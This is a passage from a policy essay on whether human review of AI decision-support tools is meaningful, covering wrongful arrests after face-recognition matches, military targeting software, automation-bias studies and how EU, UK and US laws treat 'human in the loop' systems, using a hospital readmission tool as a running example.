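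Medicare, the US public health insurance programme, began a pilot of AI-supported coverage review in six states in January 2026. It says that licensed clinicians make every decision not to pay. Mondaq's *WISeR Under Scrutiny* reports that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, has sued for records of how the pilot works. Medicare's assurance, like the phrase "augmented intelligence", covers who decides but not how long they take or how often they disagree with the software.

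### Face-recognition matches as police leads

Police departments often describe a face-recognition match as an investigative lead, a reason to look for evidence and not proof of identity. In 2025 two neighbouring police forces in North Dakota treated the same match differently.

A woman used stolen identities in a series of bank thefts in Fargo and West Fargo. Police ran the photograph from a fake identity card through Clearview AI's software, which matched it to Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee. West Fargo's police reviewed the match and declined to seek charges because nothing else supported it, but a Fargo detective sought a warrant. Lipps spent nearly six months in jail before prosecutors dropped the charges, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*.

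Lipps alleges that the detective never checked the travel or financial records that placed her in Tennessee, about 1,200 miles away. She points out in her complaint that West Fargo's rules forbid officers to rely on a match alone, according to Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*. Fargo officials acknowledged investigative errors in March 2026, but the police deny wrongdoing in response to her lawsuit, according to CaraComp's *Facial Recognition False Arrest* (2026).

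Officers might not follow a rule that a match is only a lead. A detective in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud in 2024, and Osorio alleges in a lawsuit that the city had such a rule. Prosecutors dropped the charges when he showed he had not been at the bank. In November 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss the lawsuit, writing that police may not arrest someone on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that the detective does not have automatic immunity at this stage.

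In Reno, Nevada, a casino's software matched a visitor, Jason Killinger, to a man it had banned. The police officer who responded saw Killinger's driving licence, which had Killinger's photograph and a different name from the banned man's. The officer suspected that Killinger had conspired with someone at the motor vehicle department, called a supervisor and arrested him. This looks like a clear commission error, since the officer explained away good evidence that the match was wrong. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* reports that the officer later took full responsibility under oath. The department had no policy on such matches, and Killinger's lawyer blames the city for failing to train its officers.

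Police in Florida had time to check a facial recognition result before arresting Robert Dillon. The software included him in a list of possible matches in December 2023, and they arrested him the following August. According to his complaint, described in Common Dreams' *Florida Man's Wrongful Arrest Suit Highlights Dangers of AI Facial Recognition*, the investigating officer treated his place on that list as a near-certain identification and left evidence in his favour out of the warrant application. One of the sheriff's offices involved declined to comment because of the lawsuit.

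Attack of the Fanboy cites an expert's count of at least 16 known wrongful arrests in the United States after face-recognition matches. The count leaves out matches that officers checked and rejected, as in West Fargo, so it can't measure how often review works. It also leaves out any wrongful arrest that nobody traced to the software. A lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union says police sometimes deliberately don't record that they used the software.

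### Military target recommendations

Armed forces also describe targeting software as support for a commander's decision. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) discusses the American Maven Smart System, which combines images and other data to identify targets. Using it, 20 people in one army corps matched the performance of a targeting unit that had needed more than 2,000 support staff during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the war against Iran, the system reportedly gave commanders in minutes information that used to take hours or days.

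We can't infer how long a commander spends on each target from how quickly it was prepared. In Gaza, Israel's forces have used a system called Lavender to help identify suspected combatants. Early reports said people had only seconds to judge each recommendation. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong, and that Israel's use of the system reflected how much confidence commanders required before accepting a target.

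If so, that threshold deserves as much scrutiny as the time spent on each name. A lower threshold produces more targets and more mistaken ones, and an officer who reviews recommendations one at a time cannot change it. Whoever set the threshold would then share responsibility for a mistake, just as hospital managers share responsibility for showing only 40 patients. Armed forces rarely publish how often commanders reject recommended targets or who was held responsible for errors, so outsiders can't judge military review as they can, at least partly, judge review by insurers and police.

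Kahn and colleagues ran an experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The cadets had 7 or 10 seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile. They then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. In the easier rounds, cadets changed their answer to match wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9% for 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Cadets also followed advice more often when they learned that its source had been thoroughly tested.

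Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education helps, though they say they can't prove it. The cadets may instead have had less reason to change their minds because they were better at the task. During practice, they identified 77% of aircraft correctly, compared with 52% for the public. The public also took the test three years earlier. The cadets took the survey for a little course credit, so it is a poor guide to what officers do in a war.

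Distrusting the machine can also lead to deaths. In 1988 an American warship, the USS Vincennes, shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues say that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

### Green's objection and the conditions for effective review

Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that requiring human review can make matters worse. He says people mostly cannot do what such policies expect of them, so the policies create a false sense of security. An agency can adopt an inaccurate or unfair algorithm, answer objections by pointing to the human reviewer, and avoid accountability for the harm. The reviewer may then be blamed for errors they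 had little control over, a position Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

Green's warning fits the insurers and police departments because each could point to a person who formally made the decision. It also applies to the term "augmented intelligence", which offers the same reassurance. If a hospital's managers believe a physician will catch any error, they have less reason to ask whether the tool is good enough to use.

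But the argument depends on its first step, which is too general. Review by the Swedish radiologists and the child-protection teams was part of an arrangement that worked. A defender of human oversight can accept Green's evidence and reply that most failures happened where reviewers lacked time, independent information or the authority to refuse. Agencies should then have to provide all three, and show that they work, before relying on a reviewer.

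Time for review is the easiest thing to check. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls approval of every decision the strongest and slowest form of human control, and warns that it turns into rubber-stamping as the number of cases rises. An organisation that wants careful review must therefore limit how many cases each person handles. But the Florida arrest came eight months after the match, so time doesn't help unless someone uses it to look for evidence.

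A reviewer who has independent information can check the output against it. West Fargo's police looked for other evidence, found none and stopped. Reviewers can also protect their judgment by forming it before they see the output. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that even physicians deferred more to AI when they saw its recommendation before making up their minds. Designs that make people decide first reduce overreliance, but people like and trust them less, according to *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026). A hospital that lets its physicians choose the design they like best may therefore get worse review.

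The independent information can come from other software. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians diagnosed six cases with ChatGPT's advice, half of it wrong. Some also saw ChatGPT's usual accuracy and a red, amber or green rating of each answer, based on the judgments of three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Such ratings help people decide which answers to check, but they would help less if all the models made the same mistake.

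Reviewers need the authority to reject an AI's output, and a "reject" button doesn't give them that if they are punished for using it. If naviHealth disciplined staff for departing from its predictions, those staff lacked this authority, whatever their job descriptions said. Reviewers must also want to use it. *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (EU Policy Lab, 2025) reports that professionals interviewed for the European Commission's study often put their company's interests ahead of fairness. It recommends clear guidelines on when to override AI, and giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. TechDispatch (2025), a European data-protection paper, likewise warns against assuming that reviewers know what to do, can do it and have suitable intentions.

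These conditions cost money and use up some of the time the software saves. The Swedish screening programme kept most of the saving by reserving second readings for the scans the software scored as riskiest. A hospital could similarly have a nurse look briefly at all 400 patients and ask the physician to study those whose risk the nurse rated differently from the readmission tool.

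## Whether legal duties follow the description or the function

A hospital that pays a nurse to look over all 400 inpatients will want to know whether the law requires that safeguard. A vendor might try to avoid legal duties by describing its product as "support", and a hospital might try to avoid them by pointing to the physician who makes the final decision. Lawmakers have mostly refused to let a product's label determine which duties apply, but they disagree about whether the physician's role should.

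### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, entered into force in August 2024. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions". Because this definition includes recommendations as well as decisions, a readmission tool that learned its scoring from past patients falls under the Act whether its vendor calls it artificial intelligence, augmented intelligence or neither.

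Most of the Act's demanding duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system can be high-risk in two ways. It can be a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that an outside body must assess before sale, as with many medical devices. Its intended purpose can also appear in Annex III, a list of sensitive uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and deciding who is eligible for public services. The guidelines are a consultation draft and are not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

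For the listed uses, the European Commission says in a draft that human involvement "has no effect on the classification", because a person's presence doesn't change what the system is for. Human oversight is one of the duties that apply once a system is classified as high-risk. In one of the draft's examples, a chatbot answers a case handler's legal questions about a particular person's application for care benefits. The chatbot is high-risk even though the handler remains responsible for the final decision.

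Providers can still claim an exemption under Article 6(3) for systems that perform a narrow procedural task, improve work a person has already finished, detect patterns in past decisions, or prepare for an assessment. The exemption exists because such systems normally don't affect the substance of a decision. Human involvement can help a provider show that a system's task is this limited, but adding a reviewer is not enough.

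| Could be exempt | Not exempt |
|---|---|
| Summarising medical reports for a case handler who must review the relevant information | Assessing healthcare applications to determine which ones an outside body should examine in depth |
| Telling a case handler an applicant's age | Advising a case handler on how the law applies to that applicant |
| Filing visa documents in fixed folders | Ranking the documents, hiding some or marking them "less useful" |

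The readmission tool would not qualify for the exemption. Scoring and ranking go beyond a narrow procedural task, and evaluating specific cases goes beyond preparing for an assessment. The Act also denies the exemption to any system that profiles people, and a readmission score is a form of profiling because it uses personal data to predict something about a person's health.

The distinction between summarising and ranking is less clear than the table suggests. A summary of a long medical record also leaves things out, and a case handler short of time may never open the original. The draft addresses this by requiring the handler to review the relevant information. People often fail to do this kind of checking, yet the exemption for summaries depends on it.

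### A public hospital and a private one

The readmission tool's inclusion in the Annex III list depends partly on who runs the hospital. The relevant entry covers systems used by or on behalf of public authorities to evaluate people's eligibility for essential public services, including healthcare. It would not cover a tool that a private hospital uses on its own behalf, but it would probably cover one used by a hospital set up under public law. It might also cover one used by a private hospital to which a public authority had delegated the work.

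Two of the European Commission's examples resemble the readmission tool. A system that local authorities use to share out limited hours of home care is high-risk because it influences who gets care. A system that only identifies people who need preventive care is not high-risk, provided nobody uses its output to prioritise or exclude them. If a public hospital offered follow-up care to every patient the tool flagged and to anyone else who needed it, the tool might therefore not be high-risk. If the hospital had only 40 places and filled them from the ranking, the same model would look much more like the home-care system, and so would be more likely to count as high-risk.

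A private hospital's tool could still be high-risk as a medical device. EU device law covers software meant to predict or prevent disease, and generally requires outside assessment of software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment. A vendor could argue that its readmission tool is not a device, because readmission is an event rather than a disease. If the tool is a device and needs outside assessment, the Article 6(3) exemption isn't available, because that exemption applies only to uses listed in Annex III.

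### What a vendor's description can change

The seller's description matters under the AI Act as evidence of purpose. The Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use the provider intends, as specified in its instructions, technical documents and sales material. Calling a tool "augmented intelligence" in a brochure would change nothing because the phrase doesn't describe a use, but saying that it "helps hospitals decide who gets follow-up care" could bring it within Annex III.

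A vendor might therefore advertise the same software as a dashboard for planning beds. The European Commission warns that excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service won't work if the vendor's examples or marketing promote them. If the vendor consistently presents the dashboard as a bed-planning tool and the hospital starts using it to allocate care, the hospital may take on the provider's duties in the vendor's place, because it has changed the system's purpose. Those duties include documenting and testing the system's design, which few hospitals are equipped to do.

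Splitting the product into one module that calculates the scores and another that displays the top 40 wouldn't help either. The draft would treat them as a single system because together they influence decisions about individuals.

The exemption is easier to abuse because providers decide for themselves whether their systems qualify. A provider that decides its system is exempt avoids the main high-risk duties, but it must still record its reasons and register the system in an EU database. Regulators can demand the assessment, overrule it, and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

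The Commission wanted to drop the registration requirement, but Mondaq's *Council Of The EU Gives AI Omnibus Final Green Light* reports that the attempt failed. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, simplified the entries but kept registration, which it describes as "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". Without the database, outsiders would have no list of the decision-support products whose makers had decided that the products merely assist human decisions.

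### Human oversight, but not yet

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret the output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, override or disregard the output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These duties resemble the conditions under which review tends to work, but neither article sets a minimum time per case or expressly requires a hospital to show its physicians the patients a list leaves out.

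None of this binds hospitals or vendors yet. The July amendment postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products such as medical devices, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains. Annex III duties had been due in August 2026. Lawmakers cited late technical standards and slow national preparations, and they set new dates that don't depend on when the standards appear.

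The Act also exempts high-risk systems already on the market or in use before the relevant date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. According to Legal 500, regulators are to judge this for each type and model, not for each copy sold. The Commission's draft gives older systems intended for public authorities until 2 August 2030 to comply. A private hospital could therefore buy a readmission device in 2029 that didn't have to meet Article 14, as long as the same model had been on the market before August 2028 and its design hadn't significantly changed. A competing model launched in 2029 would have to comply.

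### How a credit score became a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, decisions authorised by law and explicit consent. Article 22 does not apply when a person truly makes the decision, so organisations have a strong reason to say that their software only advises.

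SCHUFA, a German credit agency, relied on that argument. It sells lenders a score that estimates how likely someone is to repay. A lender refused a loan to an applicant, known in court as OQ, after SCHUFA supplied unfavourable information. OQ asked SCHUFA for the underlying data. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method but withheld the weight of each factor as a trade secret. It said it only sent information to its business partners, and that they made the decisions.

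The Court of Justice rejected this defence in December 2023, in case C-634/21. It started from the three conditions in Article 22: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must affect the person significantly.

The GDPR doesn't define "decision", and the Court read the word broadly enough to include calculating a probability about someone's ability to pay. The second condition was easy to meet, since SCHUFA's software produced the score automatically by profiling OQ. For the third, the Court relied on the referring German court's finding that lenders refused the loan in almost all cases when a score was too low. The Court reasoned that because the lender "draws strongly" on the score, the score itself significantly affects the applicant.

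The Court was also worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not owe OQ an explanation of automated decision-making, and the lender couldn't give one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. By treating the score as the decision, the Court placed the duty to explain on the company that had the information.

The judgment makes the legal status of a score depend on how other people use it. The same score could count as a decision if one lender follows it almost automatically, but only as information if another weighs it against pay slips and an interview. Neither SCHUFA's description of its role nor the design of its software made a difference. A company that sells scores may therefore not know whether it is making decisions until it learns how its customers use the scores.

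### Applying Article 22 to the list of 40

A court could apply the same reasoning to patients whom the readmission tool leaves off its list, though SCHUFA concerned a company that supplied scores to someone else. The patients would first have to show that missing follow-up care affected them significantly. That seems plausible for someone who needed an early clinic appointment, but less plausible for someone who would have received a brief phone call.

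They would also have to show that the physician draws strongly on the list, and the "almost all cases" test works badly here. If a conscientious physician replaces ten of the 40 names with patients she has found herself, she still leaves out 350 of the 360 unlisted patients, so 97% of the tool's exclusions stand. Most of those patients didn't need follow-up care, and she might have left them out even without the tool. High agreement is better evidence in lending, where a refusal usually disappoints someone who asked for a loan. In the hospital case, a court would learn more from whether she opened any unlisted records and had time to do so.

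If the court found that the decision was automated, the hospital would face stricter rules than a lender. Article 22 allows such decisions to use health data only with the patient's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and it requires suitable safeguards in either case. A hospital therefore has more to gain than most organisations from proving that its reviewers really make the decisions.

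Uber removed drivers from its app for suspected fraud and said that its staff had reviewed the cases. A district court in Amsterdam accepted that account in 2021, but in April 2023 the city's court of appeal held that Uber had not shown the review to be much more than a symbolic act, and treated the removals as automated decisions. Naming the employees involved was not enough without evidence of what they had examined and whether they were qualified to judge it.

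The United Kingdom wrote a similar idea into statute with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose replacement for the British version of Article 22 took effect in February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and anyone assessing this must consider how far profiling produced the decision. The Act otherwise loosened the law by allowing organisations to make many significant decisions automatically if they tell people, let them contest the result and provide human intervention on request. The Act kept tighter limits for health data, so a British hospital would still have to show that its physician's involvement was meaningful.

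### American medical device law

In the United States, Congress made the human reviewer part of the test for whether clinical software is a medical device at all. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision-support software is not a device if it meets four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals from diagnostic equipment.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
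- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the professional is not meant to rely primarily on them.

The last condition comes closer than any other rule here to giving "augmented intelligence" a legal meaning. It is stricter than the label, because a tool that gives physicians a veto but no access to its reasoning would not satisfy it. It is also a test of intention. The vendor has to make independent review possible, but the statute doesn't require anyone to check whether physicians do it.

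The readmission tool meets the first two conditions if it reads only diagnoses, test results and past admissions. The third is less certain. In 2022 guidance, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) said that software giving a risk score for a specific disease went beyond supporting a professional. Readmission is not a specific disease, but a list with percentages resembles such a score. The agency relaxed its approach in January 2026. It said, for example, that it did not intend to enforce device rules against software that offers a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, if the software meets the other conditions.

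The fourth condition is hardest to apply to what the tool omits. The tool gives reasons beside each of the 40 names, so a physician can check whether two admissions in the past year justify a high score, but it gives none for leaving out the other 360 patients. If leaving a patient off is also a recommendation, the physician cannot review its basis without reopening the record and guessing how the model weighed it. A vendor could easily fix this by letting physicians see every patient's score and reasons on request.

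The description could matter a good deal under another exclusion from device regulation. The Cures Act excludes software for the administrative support of a health facility, including "population health management" and the analysis of past claims to predict future use of services. This exclusion has no condition about independent review. A vendor could describe the readmission tool as a way to plan the workload of follow-up staff, and physicians could use the same 40 names to choose who gets care.

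A vendor's description of its tool as administrative would not be conclusive, because the FDA can infer a product's intended use from labels, advertising and the circumstances of its sale. Advertisements promising better treatment for individual patients would undermine that description. But the vendor still has an incentive to choose the blander wording, and a hospital that reads it may not know that physicians were supposed to be able to check the tool's reasoning.

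### Replacing a decision or contributing to it

American states have drawn the boundary in different places. California's privacy regulations cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making. Technology substantially replaces it when a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. From January 2027, businesses that use such technology for significant decisions about jobs, housing, lending, education or healthcare must notify people, explain on request how the technology works and, in many cases, let people opt out.

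A physician who approved the list from the top down would fail this test even if she had full power to reject the list, because she would not have considered anything else. But the regulations will rarely apply to a readmission tool, because California's privacy law mainly covers for-profit businesses and exempts patient information that medical privacy laws already protect.

The same state uses a much wider definition for employment. Its civil rights regulations, in force since October 2025, apply to automated systems that make a decision or facilitate a human one. An employer that uses software to rank applicants is still covered by those rules if a manager reads every application, though that review could take the software outside the privacy regulations.

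Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, also covered any system that was a "substantial factor" in a consequential decision, meaning that its output assisted in making the decision and could alter the result. The readmission list clearly meets both conditions. However, the Act exempted healthcare organisations covered by federal privacy law if a provider had to take action to implement the AI's recommendation and the recommendation was not high-risk. Colorado's legislators delayed the Act in 2025 and continued to debate its scope, so the 2024 text shows one way to draft such a rule but may not reflect the current duties of Colorado's hospitals.

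New York City's Local Law 144 offers the best evidence of what can happen when a law depends on how much a human decides. It requires employers to publish bias audits of hiring software that substantially assists or replaces their discretion. The city's rules define that phrase narrowly, covering software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that describes a score as one consideration among several can decide for itself that no audit is due.

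Lucas Wright of Cornell University and colleagues checked the websites of 391 employers for a study published in 2024 and found audits from only 18. The researchers couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking the law, how many didn't use such software and how many had concluded that the law didn't cover theirs. This uncertainty is a drawback of the city's approach, because employers that consider themselves outside the law needn't tell anyone why. The EU's register of exempt systems should make equivalent claims of exemption visible.

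A few rules regulate the description itself. Since January 2026, California has prohibited companies from using titles or phrases that imply an AI system holds a healthcare licence. A vendor could break this rule by calling its chatbot a doctor, even if the chatbot performed well. The term "augmented intelligence" doesn't imply a licence, so the rule doesn't apply to it.

### The rules side by side

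| Rule | Does the seller's description matter? | Can a human decision-maker take the system out of scope? | The readmission tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Annex III uses (duties from December 2027) | Yes, as evidence of intended purpose | No | Probably high-risk in a public hospital with limited places |
| GDPR, Article 22 | No | Yes, if the person does not simply follow the output | Depends on how physicians use the list |
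| UK data protection law | No | Yes, if the involvement is meaningful | Depends on how physicians use the list |
| US medical device law | Yes, as evidence of intended use | Yes, if a professional can review the basis of the advice | Uncertain, mainly because of the omitted patients |
| California privacy regulations (duties from January 2027) | No | Yes, if the person understands the output, weighs other information and can change the result | Usually exempt as medical data |
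| Colorado AI Act, 2024 text | No | Usually not, with an exception for some healthcare advice | Possibly exempt |

A multinational vendor could meet all these rules with one product and still have to describe the physician's role differently in each place. In the United States, it would stress that physicians can check the basis for the tool's output. In the EU, that fact would help the vendor comply with Article 14 but would not change the tool's high-risk classification.

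Rules that exempt a system because a human makes the decision are only as reliable as the evidence about what that human does. The GDPR and British tests at least depend on the reviewer's conduct, as the Uber case showed. American device law depends mainly on what the vendor makes possible. Classifying a system under the AI Act doesn't require evidence about the reviewer, but regulators need it later to judge whether oversight under Article 14 is effective.

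### The "Super Intelligence" order

The United States recently changed the official name of AI without changing anyone's duties. The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order President Trump signed on 29 September, directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents. Agencies don't have to change existing regulations, contracts or grants.

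The reasons for the name "Super Intelligence" are close to the case for "augmented". According to the order's full text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, today's systems do more than imitate or automate human intelligence and "increasingly amplify human ingenuity". MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'* reports that Trump had a simpler objection, that "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake". The American Medical Association also starts from the idea that AI amplifies people, but its term, "augmented", stresses the human, while the White House's stresses the machine.

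The order defines Super Intelligence as whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence. That definition, in 15 U.S.C. § 9401, covers machine-based systems that make "predictions, recommendations or decisions" for objectives that humans set. Like the EU's definition, it includes systems that only advise. If a Department of Veterans Affairs hospital wrote a new report on its readmission tool, it would have to call the tool Super Intelligence, even if the tool ranked three in ten pairs of patients in the wrong order.

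The law firm Arnold & Porter concludes that the order changes no statute, places no obligations on private parties and contains no penalties. Trump later called people who still say "artificial intelligence" "the enemy", but named no consequence for them. The firm advises companies to watch their wording when they deal with agencies, and suggests they may still want to use the older term when citing existing laws and contracts.

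*Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that the State Department describes one programme as its main effort on "Super Intelligence", then uses "AI" four times further down the same page. In the technology industry, "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical system that surpasses the best human minds in nearly every field. California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". A company that sells a readmission tool to a federal hospital and a Californian one may therefore find it described under two names, even though it does the same thing in both.

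The order could still lead to a change in duties. It gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition of Super Intelligence that reflects the "transformative" capabilities the order describes. The adviser must also consider whether it should replace the existing definition of AI. Only Congress can make that change, and Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, has said Congress will use the term only for models at or near superintelligence.

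A narrower definition would matter most for modest tools. A readmission score doesn't enable new forms of creativity or do anything that was previously impossible. If Congress replaced the current definition with one based on those abilities, federal laws that now cover such a tool could stop applying to it, even if its code and the patients it leaves off the list stayed the same.
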